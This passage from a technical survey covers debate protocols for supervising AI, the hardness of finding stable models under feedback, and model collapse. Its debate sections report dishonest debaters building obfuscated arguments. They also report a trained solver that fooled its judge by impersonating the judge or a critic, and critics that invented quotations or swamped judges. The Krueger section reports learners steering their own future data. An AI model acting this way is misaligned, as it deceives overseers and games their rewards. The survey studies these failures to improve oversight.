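This function has fixed points at about 0.010, 0.49 and 1. A model that starts with an error rate below 0.49 improves until it is wrong about 1% of the time, and one that starts above 0.49 gets worse until it is always wrong. The low-error fixed point also depends on the attempts being independent, but copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes.

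### Debate and the flaw nobody can find

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a different way to supervise hard tasks. Two AI systems argue about the answer to a question, a human judge picks the winner, and training rewards each system for winning. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, honesty is the winning strategy, and Irving and colleagues hoped that both debaters would try to tell the truth in every Nash equilibrium.

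"AI Safety via Debate" proves that if both debaters play perfectly, a judge with limited time can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a moderate amount of memory but possibly an enormous amount of time. The paper also assumes that training is stable near the equilibria. Otherwise, debaters might learn to be honest, forget how to answer lies, and then lose to a debater that starts lying again.

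Real debaters do not play perfectly. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe tests, many on physics questions, with human debaters. A dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong but in which neither could find the error. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument.

For example, a debater can argue that a large composite number is prime by splitting the possible factors into ranges and claiming that each range contains none. An opponent can quickly show that the number is not prime, so at least one claim must be false. But finding which one would mean factoring the number, which may be infeasible. The judge cannot reject every long argument that a single error could ruin, because many correct arguments are like this too. Barnes and Christiano think the problem also limits amplification.

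*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2024) removed the need for an honest debater with unlimited computing power, but the debaters then have to write out the whole argument in steps a human could judge.

### Prover–estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a form of debate in which the opponent can express doubt about an argument without locating the flaw. A prover answers the question and breaks its argument into subclaims. The opponent, called the estimator, assigns a probability to each subclaim. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. At the end, a human judges one small claim.

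Suppose the prover splits the possible factors into ten ranges, and exactly one of its ten claims is false. The estimator gives each claim a probability of 0.9. If the prover cannot locate the factor either, it can only guess. Betting that a probability is too low gains it 0.1 nine times in ten and loses it 0.9 once in ten, so it gains nothing on average.

An honest prover can do better if its argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most δ, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρδ. If two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, a quarter of these positive studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. If an argument needs all q of its steps, ρ is q.

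Take a debate with one round of subclaims and ρ = 4. The true answer is yes, the prover says yes, and the estimator gives this a probability of only 1 − e. Let δ be the estimator's largest error on a subclaim. The honest prover's expected payoff is at least

(1 − e)/16 + (e − 4δ)/4 + δ = 1/16 + 3e/16.

The first term rewards agreement between the prover's answer and the estimator's initial probability. The second rewards the prover for showing that the estimator's probabilities for the subclaims do not fit its initial one, and the third comes from the human's final judgement. The estimator can avoid one penalty only by incurring another at least as large, so it does best with e = 0. The honest prover gets at least 1/16, while a prover that always lies can expect almost no reward against a good enough estimator.

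With d rounds of subclaims, the honest payoff is at least 1/ρ^(d+1). Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the prover is right with probability above 1 − 5ε in every approximate Stackelberg equilibrium led by the prover. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player commits to a strategy and the other chooses its best reply. The theorem assumes that the prover knows the answers to its subclaims and has a stable argument on all but a fraction ε/ρ^(d+1) of questions. Training must also come within ε/ρ^(d+1) of the best payoffs. To guarantee 90% accuracy with ρ = 4 and five rounds, both tolerances are 0.02/4,096, or about 1 in 200,000.

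The proof does not provide the estimator. It constructs one by a form of gradient descent that needs the true answers at every step, so nobody could run the procedure on questions that people can't answer. The estimator's size also grows as 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per round. For ten subclaims this factor is about a billion. (The theorem in the original preprint was wrong because of how it defined stability, and a version from July 2026 corrects it.)

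Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) acknowledge in *Prover-Estimator Debate* that they have not settled whether most questions have stable arguments in practice. Barnes replied in the comments that the protocol does not solve the original examples of obfuscation. She said the difficulty was always accepting good arguments that look like obfuscated ones, and that this protocol rejects both if they are unstable. Irving added that the two debaters need similar knowledge, since a much stronger prover could hide flaws that the estimator had no way to suspect.

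### A stronger equilibrium

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. One debater, Alice, breaks a claim into subclaims and says which are true. The other, Bob, checks whether the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the subclaims. If it is, Alice loses. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities he can calculate from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

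Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support a claim, when in fact most do not. At least 17 of those 66 reports must be false, so one picked at random is false more than a quarter of the time. If Alice had said 50 of 99, one false report could have changed the majority, and Bob would have rejected the argument as too sensitive.

Honesty is now a dominant strategy. If Alice knows a stable argument for the truth and uses it, Alice wins whatever Bob does, and Bob's procedure works against any lie. This holds for each question separately, whereas the earlier theorem covers only the average over many questions. Li and colleagues expect this to make training much more stable, because the best strategy no longer depends on what the opponent has learned.

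But a single debate may catch a lie with a probability of only 1/ρ^d. With ρ = 4 and five rounds, this is 1 in 1,024, so catching a lie with 95% probability could take about 3,000 debates. That is far fewer than the 9.5 billion claims in a full tree with 99 branches at each step, but the low chance of being caught in any one debate does little to deter lying. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it can use human judgement only by asking for verdicts.

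### What trained debaters do

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained small language models in prover–estimator debate on questions about long passages. With a 1-billion-parameter model, the estimator's accuracy stayed near 0.6, the prover's average reward stayed mostly negative, and the prover hardly changed from its starting model. Models with 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no clear learning either. In a sample debate, the prover's subclaims drifted from the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator answered close to 0.5 throughout.

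Guan and Hou blame their results on a mismatch between the game's incentives and gradient-based training, and say the results do not refute the theory. Too little training could also explain the results, since the smallest prover received at most 20 updates.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, had more success with a simpler game and a much stronger model. A Gemini model learned both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise solutions, while a weaker, fixed model judged whether each answer was right. The solver's reward was the share of eight judgements in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share. For comparison, the researchers also trained a solver without a critic.

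Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge. Its reward rose while its accuracy fell, and by 60% of the way through training it was impersonating the judge or a critic in almost every answer. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one, and then stayed near its peak. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3% accuracy.

To test whether the players' strategies were settling or cycling, Kenton and colleagues matched solvers against critics from slightly earlier and later in training. After about 40% of training, the results were fairly stable, with no clear cycles.

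However, the players did not reach the honest equilibrium that Irving and colleagues had hoped for. The critic rarely conceded, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions, and it quibbled about the wording of problems. With a weaker judge, it invented quotations. Without a word limit, it learned to overwhelm the judge with long critiques and won almost every debate. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

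### How much a partly trained model inherits

One defence of equilibrium arguments is that they show what training rewards. If lying is the winning strategy at equilibrium, better training will make models lie more effectively, so designers should want an honest equilibrium even if they never quite reach it. Further training made the solver without a critic less accurate, which illustrates the danger.

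A model can be close to equilibrium in its payoff but far from it in its behaviour. In the cycle of A, B and C, a model that always answers A still wins a third of the time against its worst opponent, only one sixth below the equilibrium mixture's one half. Similarly, an approximate fixed point need not be near an exact one.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using the prover's average payoff to check whether training has succeeded, since it should be high only if the prover is usually right. They prove that some estimator can keep a lying prover's payoff low, but the trained estimator may not be that one, so a high payoff could mean that the prover is honest or that the estimator is weak. They therefore recommend updating the estimator several times for each update to the prover, to keep the estimator close to its best response.

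*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that theories of debate should focus on learning, instead of asking only which answers a judge could certify. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) tries to build a full argument that a system is safe from debate, and concludes that this argument "is not strong with current techniques". According to a summary of the sketch, the argument also needs a solution to obfuscated arguments, reliable human input, guarantees that training explores enough alternatives, and continued training during deployment. Even with all of these, the argument claims safety only where no single mistake would be very harmful.

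## Whether a fixed point can be computed or learned

The theorems about debate assume that training comes close to an equilibrium. It might not, either because any algorithm would take too long to find the equilibrium or because the learning rule that developers use moves away from it.

### Following a line to its end

Computer scientists often show that a problem is hard by proving it NP-hard. That method does not suit finding a fixed point, because the theorem guarantees that one exists and the method is meant for questions whose answer may be no, such as whether any assignment of true and false satisfies a formula. In 1994 Christos Papadimitriou defined a separate class, PPAD, for problems such as finding a fixed point.

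The idea comes from the proof of Sperner's lemma. Divide a large triangle into small ones and label each corner 1, 2 or 3. The large triangle's three corners get different labels, and any corner along one of its sides gets one of the two labels at the ends of that side. Call an edge whose ends are labeled 1 and 2 a door. A small triangle with all three labels has one door, and any other has two or none. The outer boundary has an odd number of doors.

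A walk enters through an outer door and leaves each small triangle by its other door, if it has one. The walk can never return to a triangle, because that would require a third door. So it must end, either at another outer door or in a triangle with all three labels. Since the number of outer doors is odd, at least one walk ends in a triangle with all three labels.

This method always works, but the walk can be very long. If the coordinates have 30 binary digits, there are about 10¹⁸ small triangles, and the walk may pass through a large share of them.

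PPAD generalises the walk. The input is two short programs, one that gives the next point on a line and one that gives the previous point. Each point has an m-bit name, so there may be as many as 2ᵐ points. Given a starting point with no predecessor, the task is to find a point where a line ends or where another line begins. A problem belongs to PPAD if an efficient program can translate it into this one. It is PPAD-complete if every PPAD problem can also be translated efficiently into it.

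Nobody has proved that PPAD-complete problems are hard, and such a proof would also show that P differs from NP, which is still an open question. The best evidence that they are hard comes from cryptography, and *No Polynomial-Time Algorithm For Tarski Fixed Points Unless Cryptographic Assumptions Fail* (Batziou, Hollender and colleagues, 2026) reviews it. Cryptographers have built lines on which each point records one stage of a long calculation with no known shortcut, such as repeatedly squaring a number. An algorithm that quickly found the end of the line would be such a shortcut. These constructions work even for a restricted problem with only one line and a counter that rises along it.

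### A game that contains a fixed-point problem

Finding an approximate Nash equilibrium is in PPAD, because Nash's theorem follows from Brouwer's and the walk finds approximate Brouwer fixed points. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou had shown by 2009 that the problem is PPAD-complete, as had Chen, Deng and Teng. Their proofs build games whose equilibrium probabilities carry out arithmetic.

If strategies are points in a cube instead of probabilities over a list of actions, a much simpler game will do. Anagnostides, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria*, use a standard construction called the imitation game. One player chooses a point x, the other chooses a point y, and their payoffs are

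−‖x − y‖² and −‖y − f(x)‖².

The first player does best by copying y and the second by choosing f(x), so at equilibrium x = y = f(x). Anyone who can find equilibria of such games can therefore find a fixed point of any continuous f. The reporter and modeller in the stop-gradient game are related in the same way as these two players.

### Stable models when feedback is slightly too strong

Retraining converges to the only stable model if ρ, which combines the strength of the feedback with the shape of the loss, is below 1. Above 1 retraining can diverge, which leaves open whether another procedure could find a stable model efficiently. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that finding one is PPAD-complete even when ρ is only slightly above 1.

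Their reduction turns any fixed-point problem into a retraining problem. Let T be a continuous function from a convex set to itself, with steepness at most L. Suppose that deploying the model x produces the outcome

g(x) = (1 − λ)x + λT(x),

where λ is a small positive number. Under squared loss, retraining moves x to g(x).

1. The stable models are exactly the fixed points of T, because g(x) − x = λ(T(x) − x).
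2. If retraining moves a model by at most ε, then T moves it by at most ε/λ.
3. The steepness of g, which equals ρ for this loss, is at most 1 − λ + λL, and so below 1 + λL.

For example, if L is 5 and λ is 0.01, then ρ is at most 1.04. If a company found a model that retraining moves by at most 0.001, it would also have found a point that T moves by at most 0.1. So if finding such a point is hard, finding such a model is hard too.

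The function g averages the old model with the new fit, as the company did in the overshooting example when it converged by moving only halfway to each new fit. Small steps always bring ρ close to 1. But they also shrink every movement, so the company has to find the stable model more precisely, and taking smaller steps doesn't make a hard problem easy.

The result holds even if the outcomes depend on the model in the simplest possible way. Anagnostides and colleagues prove it for squared loss when each outcome is a weighted sum of the model's parameters plus a constant. Without limits on the parameters, a company could find the stable model by solving linear equations. The difficulty comes from requiring each parameter to lie between 0 and 1. At a stable model, each parameter may be at 0, at 1 or in between, which gives 3ᵈ combinations for d parameters, or about 3.5 billion for 20. (The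 earlier example with g(x) = 1.5x − 0.25 has one parameter, and all three combinations are stable.)

A model is ε-stable if, roughly, no other model has a loss more than ε lower on the same data. Finding an ε-stable model is PPAD-hard even when ρ is at most about 1 + 68ε. With a tolerance of ε = 0.001, for example, hard cases exist with ρ at most about 1.068. With a smaller tolerance, hard cases exist with ρ even closer to 1.

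Developers more often cap the overall size of the parameters, which confines them to a ball instead of a cube. Anagnostides and colleagues show that finding a stable model is still PPAD-hard in a ball or any other reasonable convex set, even with only two parameters, if the answer must be exponentially precise.

### Why the boundary is at 1

When ρ is exactly 1, retraining can alternate forever, but a better procedure uses each refit to narrow down where a stable model can be. Suppose retraining moves x to g(x), and let x* be a stable model. Since g never moves two points farther apart, g(x) is at least as close to x* as x is. A single refit therefore rules out every point on x's side of the plane midway between x and g(x). For the bridge where f(p) = 1 − p, announcing 0.2 leads to 0.8, so the accurate announcement must be at least 0.5. Announcing 0.8 leads to 0.2, so it must also be at most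 0.5.

The standard ellipsoid method makes cuts like these in any number of dimensions and finds an ε-stable model in time polynomial in d and log(1/ε). The inference fails if ρ is above 1, because retraining may then move a model further from the stable one.

Efficient algorithms still exist when ρ is slightly above 1. Anagnostides and colleagues extend the ellipsoid method to cases where ρ exceeds 1 by an amount on the order of ε⁴. A 2025 algorithm by Jelena Diakonikolas allows an excess on the order of ε, in time polynomial in 1/ε. The hardness result also starts at an excess on the order of ε, so only a constant factor separates the easy and hard cases.

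The results above use the Euclidean distance between models. If distance is instead the largest difference in any one parameter, finding the fixed point of even a contraction to exponential precision is at least as hard as solving simple stochastic games, for which no polynomial-time algorithm is known.

### How many refits a company would need

PPAD-completeness leaves open the possibility that someone will discover a fast algorithm. A second result rules this out for a company that can learn about the world only by deploying a model and refitting it. In 1989 Hirsch, Papadimitriou and Vavasis proved that, for d ≥ 3, any algorithm that can only evaluate a function T needs at least

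c · ((1/ε − 10) · L)^(d−2)

evaluations in the worst case to find a point that T moves by at most ε. Here c is a constant and L is the steepness of T(x) − x. If ε is 0.05 and L is 1, each extra parameter multiplies the bound by ten.

Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues apply this bound to retraining. In their reduction, a refit returns (1 − λ)x + λT(x), which determines T(x), so a refit gives exactly as much information as one evaluation of T. Finding an approximately stable model can therefore take a number of refits that grows exponentially with the number of parameters, even if the tolerance is fixed and ρ is only slightly above 1. The bound applies to every procedure that relies on refits and requires no unproved assumption.

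Both results concern the worst response the world could have, and real people may respond in simpler ways. In strategic classification, people change their features to get a better label, as the loan applicants did in the credit-scoring simulation. Anagnostides and colleagues leave open whether stable classifiers are hard to find in the usual version of this problem, and suspect they may be easier to find there. They prove PPAD-hardness for a version in which the organisation that chooses the classifier also sets the cost of changing a feature, for example through audits and fines.

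They also consider an organisation that gives up on stability and tries to improve its results directly, changing one person's label at a time until no single change helps. Even finding a classifier where this search would stop is hard. An efficient method for finding one would also solve every problem in PLS efficiently, and no efficient algorithm is known for that class of local-search problems.

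### Responses that preserve order

A fixed point is easier to find when the response is order-preserving, like that of the depositors in the bank run. Suppose an oracle forecasts the probability of a run at each of 20 banks in steps of 0.001, and raising any forecast never lowers the probability of a run at any bank. If the oracle starts with every forecast at 0 and then repeatedly announces the probabilities that its last forecasts produced, each round raises at least one forecast by at least 0.001 until the forecasts reach a fixed point. That takes at most 20 × 1,000 = 20,000 rounds.

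The number of rounds grows in proportion to the number of possible values, so this procedure would be impractical for forecasts with 30 decimal places. A 2026 algorithm needs far fewer evaluations, on the order of 5ᵈ(log n)^(log d) for d forecasts with n possible values each. But Batziou and colleagues prove that if any one of several cryptographic assumptions holds, no algorithm can always find the fixed point in polynomial time, even if it can read the function's code.

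### Which bounds relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Many claims that a problem takes a long time used to rest on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). This says that solving 3-SAT, the problem of satisfying a formula made of three-part clauses, takes time exponential in the number n of variables. In October 2026 algorithms from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it. As Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, report, the new algorithms take

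2^O(n · log log n / √(log n))

time, which is only slightly less than exponential. They show that many bounds based on ETH survive with a slightly smaller exponent if one assumes the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Stearns and Hunt proposed in 1990 and which the new algorithms do not contradict.

Most hardness results for fixed points do not depend on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). PPAD-completeness is defined by reductions between problems, and these reductions are valid however long 3-SAT takes to solve.

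One group of results relies on PPAD-ETH, a relative of ETH. It is the assumption that finding the end of a line takes nearly exponential time in the size of the two programs. Under this assumption, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* that even very rough equilibria are hard to find. When payoffs lie between 0 and 1, they allow an "equilibrium" in which a player could gain up to 0.99 by switching strategy. For some fixed number of players, finding one still takes time that grows roughly like N^(log N), where N is the size of the payoff table. They note that the October algorithms do not directly contradict PPAD-ETH, because its definition allows for savings of that size.

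| Claim | Assumption | Effect of the refutation |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a stable model is PPAD-complete | none | none |
| Finding a stable model can take exponentially many refits | none | none |
| PPAD-complete problems have no efficient algorithm | unproved, with support from cryptography | none |
| Fixed points of order-preserving functions have no polynomial-time algorithm | any of several cryptographic assumptions, or a relative of PPAD-ETH | none directly |
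| Rough Nash equilibria take about N^(log N) time | PPAD-ETH | none directly |

Still, much of the confidence in ETH came from the failure to find a faster algorithm, and PPAD-ETH has no proof either.

### A spiral in matching pennies

Even if an equilibrium is easy to compute, learning may not lead to it. In matching pennies, suppose the players start away from the equilibrium of p = q = 1/2, and each adjusts its probability a little every round, in whichever direction raises its chance of winning. This is gradient ascent by both players at once. With a suitable step size, the updates are

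p → p + 0.1(q − 1/2) and q → q − 0.1(p − 1/2).

If the players start at p = 0.6 and q = 0.5, they circle the equilibrium. After 63 rounds they have completed one circuit, but p is now 0.637. Each update multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by 1 + 0.1², so the players keep moving outwards. After 300 rounds p is 0.525 and q is 0.944, and soon afterwards q reaches the edge of its range. With steps a tenth as large, the distance still grows, but by about 3% per circuit instead of 37%.

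Over those 300 rounds, however, the averages are close to one half, at 0.485 for p and 0.497 for q. Each round changes q by −0.1 times the current value of p − 1/2, so the sum of p − 1/2 over all rounds is ten times the net fall in q. Since q cannot fall or rise by more than 1, the average of p is within 10/n of one half after n rounds, as long as neither player has reached the edge.

No-regret learning extends this to play that reaches the edge of the range. A player's regret is how much better the best single choice in hindsight would have done than the player's actual choices. If each player's average regret is at most r, the distances of the two average probabilities from one half add up to at most 2r. Gradient ascent drives average regret toward zero if the players shrink their steps at a suitable rate and stop at the edge of the range.

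Players can play badly in each round even when their average play is right. At round 300, an opponent who knew q could win 94% of the time by choosing heads. The models trained on circular preferences showed the same pattern.

### Games in which learning cannot always reach equilibrium

Better learning rules do reach the equilibrium of matching pennies. But Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell proved in 2003 that a large class of rules must fail in some games. They call a rule uncoupled if, as in gradient ascent, each player's adjustments depend on its own payoffs and everyone's current strategies, but not on the other players' payoffs. They showed that no smooth, deterministic, uncoupled rule in continuous time converges to a Nash equilibrium in every game, or even in every game with a single equilibrium.

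In *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022), Milionis and colleagues prove that some games have no continuous learning rule that leads to a Nash equilibrium from every starting point, even if players can see one another's payoffs. They construct a game whose equilibria form a closed loop. The set of all strategy combinations is convex, so it has no hole, but the loop does. A continuous rule therefore cannot move the whole set onto the loop without tearing it. The result also holds for rules that proceed in separate steps.

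This theorem may matter little in practice, because the starting points that fail could be as few as a single unstable resting point, and any small disturbance would move the system away from it. The 2003 theorem is more relevant to machine learning, where each system usually follows the gradient of its own objective, but it does not establish how common the bad games are.

### Randomising over every deployed model

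The average in matching pennies also suggests a way to stabilise retraining. In Farina and Perdomo's scheme, a company keeps every model that a no-regret learner has deployed and picks one at random for each new case. They prove that this mixture is close to stable however the world responds, even if the response is discontinuous and ρ is far above 1.

With D(θ) again standing for the data that the model θ produces, the argument is short:

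1. In round t the learner deploys a model θₜ and observes a data point zₜ drawn from D(θₜ).
2. After n rounds, the learner's total loss exceeds that of any fixed model θ* on the same data by at most R, where R/n shrinks to zero. A no-regret learner guarantees this for every sequence of data, even if an opponent chooses each data point after seeing the current model.
3. Now pick one of the n models at random and deploy it. The expected gap between its loss and that of θ* on the resulting data is the average, over all rounds, of the expected gap on D(θₜ).
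4. Since zₜ was a fresh draw from D(θₜ), the gap in round t of the original run has the same expected value. On average, θ* therefore beats the mixture by at most R/n.

The proof uses no fixed-point theorem. It treats the world as the opponent in step 2, and a no-regret learner's guarantee holds even against the worst opponent.

Gradient descent with shrinking steps is a no-regret method if the loss is convex. Retraining is also a no-regret method if the loss is strongly convex and the company refits on all the data it has collected, not just the latest batch. For squared loss with predictions and outcomes between 0 and 1, Farina and Perdomo's bound on R/n is (1 + log n)/n, which is about 0.008 after 1,000 rounds.

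In the cutoff example, which has no stable model, the outcome is 1 if the prediction is at most 1/2 and 0 otherwise. If the company starts at 0 and refits on all past data, each prediction is the average of the outcomes so far:

0, 1, 0.5, 0.667, 0.5, 0.6, 0.5, 0.571, …

From the third round on, every odd-numbered prediction is exactly 1/2 and leads to an outcome of 1. The even-numbered predictions are slightly above 1/2, get closer to it each time, and lead to an outcome of 0. Half of the first 100 outcomes are 1, so the best fixed prediction in hindsight is 1/2, with a loss of 0.25. The mixture's loss is 0.275, and the gap shrinks as the company continues. In this example the mixture also approaches the lowest loss that any single model can achieve.

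The same argument works for several companies whose models affect one another's data. If each one uses a no-regret learner, no company could do better on average by switching to a fixed model. The argument also works if people remember earlier models, but the guarantee then applies only to the sequence of models the company deployed, because people might respond differently to a model drawn at random from that sequence later.

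None of this contradicts the hardness results, which concern a single stable model.

### What randomising gives up

The guarantee does not cover any individual model, including the last. In the cutoff example, a company that stopped after 99 rounds and kept only its final model would always predict 1/2. The outcome would always be 1, and the company would want to retrain. Averaging the parameters does not help either. The average of the first 100 predictions is about 0.51, which leads to an outcome of 0. In matching pennies, a player can play its average probability because expected winnings depend linearly on each player's strategy. A model's effect on the world may not be linear, so the company has to keep all the models or find a smaller set that works.

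The mixture is also stable only against an alternative that ignores which model was in use. If the company sorts its records by model, it will find that the outcome was 1 whenever the prediction was exactly 1/2, so a prediction of 1 would have been perfect in those cases. The randomised forecasts in Perdomo's counterexample had the same weakness.

Ruling out such improvements can make the problem computationally hard again. A correlated equilibrium leaves the players of a game no improvements of this kind. If each player has a short list of actions, an efficient algorithm can find such an equilibrium. But Anagnostides, Golowich and colleagues prove that finding one is PPAD-hard when strategies are points in a many-dimensional cube. In the imitation game, a correlated equilibrium gives a finite set of points, each of which is a weighted average of the values of f at points in the set. The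 researchers construct games in which an approximate fixed point can be extracted from any such set. The result requires high precision relative to the number of points. At lower precision, applying f repeatedly produces a suitable set.

A mixture can be stable and still perform poorly. In Perdomo's counterexample, every constant forecast is off by 0.01, so refitting can lower the squared loss by only 0.0001. This makes the best and worst of these forecasts both almost exactly stable. Farina and Perdomo acknowledge that stable solutions can have the highest possible performative risk, and leave open what kinds of response would make them optimal.

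The theorem applies to any learner with low regret, but the methods that Farina and Perdomo list are all guaranteed to have low regret only when the loss is convex in the parameters. The loss of a large neural network generally isn't convex, so developers who train one by gradient descent cannot assume that the resulting sequence of models has low regret. They could measure the regret afterwards by looking for a single network that would have done better on all the data collected so far, but failing to find one would not prove that none exists.

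## Experiments with models in feedback loops

Let f(x) be the state of a feedback loop one pass after it was in state x. Running the loop for one pass gives the value of f at a single point. Running it from two different states also gives the average slope of f between them. For instance, if raising x from 0.2 to 0.4 raises f(x) from 0.5 to 0.6, the slope is 0.5, and the loop would settle at 0.8 if f were a straight line. But the experiment doesn't measure f near 0.8, and the slope may change before that point.

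Most experiments on trained models run the feedback loop only once or a few times. They show how strongly a model responds to a change in its data, but they seldom show whether the loop has a fixed point or is near one.

### Retraining neural networks

*Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) adapts the contraction theorem for retraining to neural networks by measuring the distance between two models' predictions instead of their parameters. Squared loss is strongly convex in the prediction, whatever model produces it. Comparing predictions also suits the problem because loan applicants, for example, respond to a bank's scores, not to its network's weights.

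In exchange, the theorem needs a stronger assumption about how people respond. Similar predictions must lead to data distributions with similar densities everywhere, so people cannot all move to a value nobody had before, such as one just past a cutoff. Under the weaker assumption that the response is small in earth mover's distance, retraining can alternate between two models forever, however weak the response is.

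The guarantee is also weaker for networks than for some other models. Retraining converges to a unique stable model if averaging the predictions of any two models in the class always gives the predictions of another model in the class. Networks of a fixed size generally lack this property, so the theorem guarantees only that retraining ends up near a stable predictor. The guaranteed distance shrinks as the networks get better at approximating the ideal predictions. Mofakhami and colleagues omitted this distinction from the published theorem, which they later corrected.

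"Performative Prediction with Neural Networks" tested its theory in a version of Perdomo and colleagues' credit-scoring simulation. The network had six hidden units and predicted default with values between 0 and 1 − δ. An applicant with prediction p had a probability of p + δ of exchanging some features for those of a random applicant. The contraction factor is then (1 − δ)/δ in the ideal case and twice that for networks, so for networks it is below 1, and the theorem applies, if δ is above about 0.67. In runs with δ at 0.7 and 0.9, the loss stabilized as predicted.

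A large δ means the network has little influence. When δ is 0.9, every applicant exchanges features with a probability between 0.9 and 1, whatever the network predicts. The experiment therefore supports convergence under mild feedback. Its plots show loss and accuracy, but two networks can have the same loss and make different predictions. A more direct test would start from several different networks and compare their predictions for the same applicants after each round.

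### Learners that exploit their influence

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested whether learners change their future data to make it easier to predict, in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. In one test, a learner predicts two random numbers that are both zero on average, so the best prediction for each is 0. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first will be exactly 0 in the next round. Doing this adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error in the current round, but lets the learner predict the first number without error in the next.

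Learners trained with ordinary gradient descent passed the test by predicting values near 0, as the stop-gradient analysis implies. The researchers then added population-based training, an outer loop that trains many learners in parallel, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and varies their learning rates. Learners in large populations often failed the test.

The other test is a prisoner's dilemma in which the opponent's move is the learner's own previous move. Defecting pays 0.5 more than cooperating in the current round but lowers the next reward by 1. A learner that always defects therefore earns −0.5 per round, while one that always cooperates earns 0. Krueger and colleagues set the learners to maximise only the current reward, so a learner that works as intended should defect. A simple policy-gradient learner defected, but population-based training often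 led to cooperation.

An outer loop can produce this result by evaluating learners over several rounds. Comparing rewards from only one round can also produce it, because a learner that is cooperating now probably cooperated in the previous round too, and so has a higher reward.

Q-learning sometimes failed without any outer loop. In three of five runs it cooperated 80–90% of the time, and its value estimates for the two moves stayed close together. Krueger and colleagues attribute this to the correlation between successive moves. While the learner cooperates, its occasional random defections earn high rewards, so its estimate for defecting slowly rises. When it switches to defecting, its reward soon drops to −0.5, the estimate falls, and it switches back. A learner can therefore cooperate at a steady rate even though its policy keeps changing and is not at a fixed point.

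The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves learners between copies of the environment so that one learner's sacrifice benefits another. It reduced failures in both tests to nearly the level seen without an outer loop, although in one setting with ten learners, they still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

Context swapping did not work in a simulated news service where showing users an article increased their interest in its topic, and users who disliked the top article became less likely to return. In 20 trials, population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but users' interests also changed faster and further. Usually only one type of user remained after a few hundred steps. This looks like a fixed point, and a bad one for a service that wants a broad audience. But Krueger and colleagues built the drift into the simulation, so the experiment shows that an outer loop can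 speed up drift, but not how much drift real services cause.

### Models trained on their own output

As generated text and images spread online, new models increasingly train on the output of older ones. Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*, treat this as a fixed-point problem in which each new model is the best fit to a mixture of real data and the previous model's output.

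With unlimited samples, the model that best fits the real data is a fixed point of retraining on any mixture of real data and the model's own output. No model fits the real data better, and none fits this model's output better than the model itself, so it also fits the mixture best. Bertrand and colleagues' convergence theorem requires a large enough share of real data and a first model close enough to this fixed point.

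Without real data, every model is a fixed point of retraining, because it is already the best fit to its own output. Errors from finite samples then go uncorrected. Bertrand and colleagues prove that a Gaussian (a bell curve) collapses to a single point if each generation is fitted only to samples from the previous one. Its expected width halves about every 25 generations with 10 samples per generation, and about every 275 generations with 100 samples.

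A simpler example, in which each model learns only the average of its data, shows how real data help. The unit of error is the typical error of the first model, which is trained on real data.

- If each later generation trains only on the previous one's output, the errors add up like a random walk. After 100 generations, the typical error is 10 units.
- If a tenth of the data in each generation is fresh real data, every round also removes a tenth of the existing error. The typical error levels off at about 2.3 units.
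- If every generation adds its output to all earlier data, generation n typically moves the average by only 1/n of a unit. The typical error never exceeds 1.3 units.

Fresh real data make retraining a contraction with a factor of 0.9, so each round pulls the average back towards the true value. Accumulated data only make the updates smaller, and the model settles at a point that depends on its early errors. Shrinking updates are therefore weak evidence that a model is returning to the right fixed point.

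Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, proved a similar bound for linear models and tested data accumulation on language models with 9 to 125 million parameters. They trained a model on short children's stories, used it to generate an equally large set of new stories, trained a fresh model with the new set, and repeated the process. The loss on held-out stories rose over the generations when each new set replaced the old one, but stayed level or fell when the sets accumulated.

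Accumulation also gives later models more data. To check whether this explained the result, the researchers replaced the old stories with generated sets that grew at the same rate. The models still got worse, though more slowly. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the experiment measures drift from a fixed data set rather than from human writing.

Accumulation worked less well for a model that generates faces. The model's error kept rising slowly, and its pictures lost details such as glasses. Bertrand and colleagues found that a stronger image model produced faces of similar quality whether they retrained it on real photographs or on an equal mix of real and generated ones. *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026) reports experiments in which language models collapsed with no real data but remained stable when a tenth of the data was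 real.

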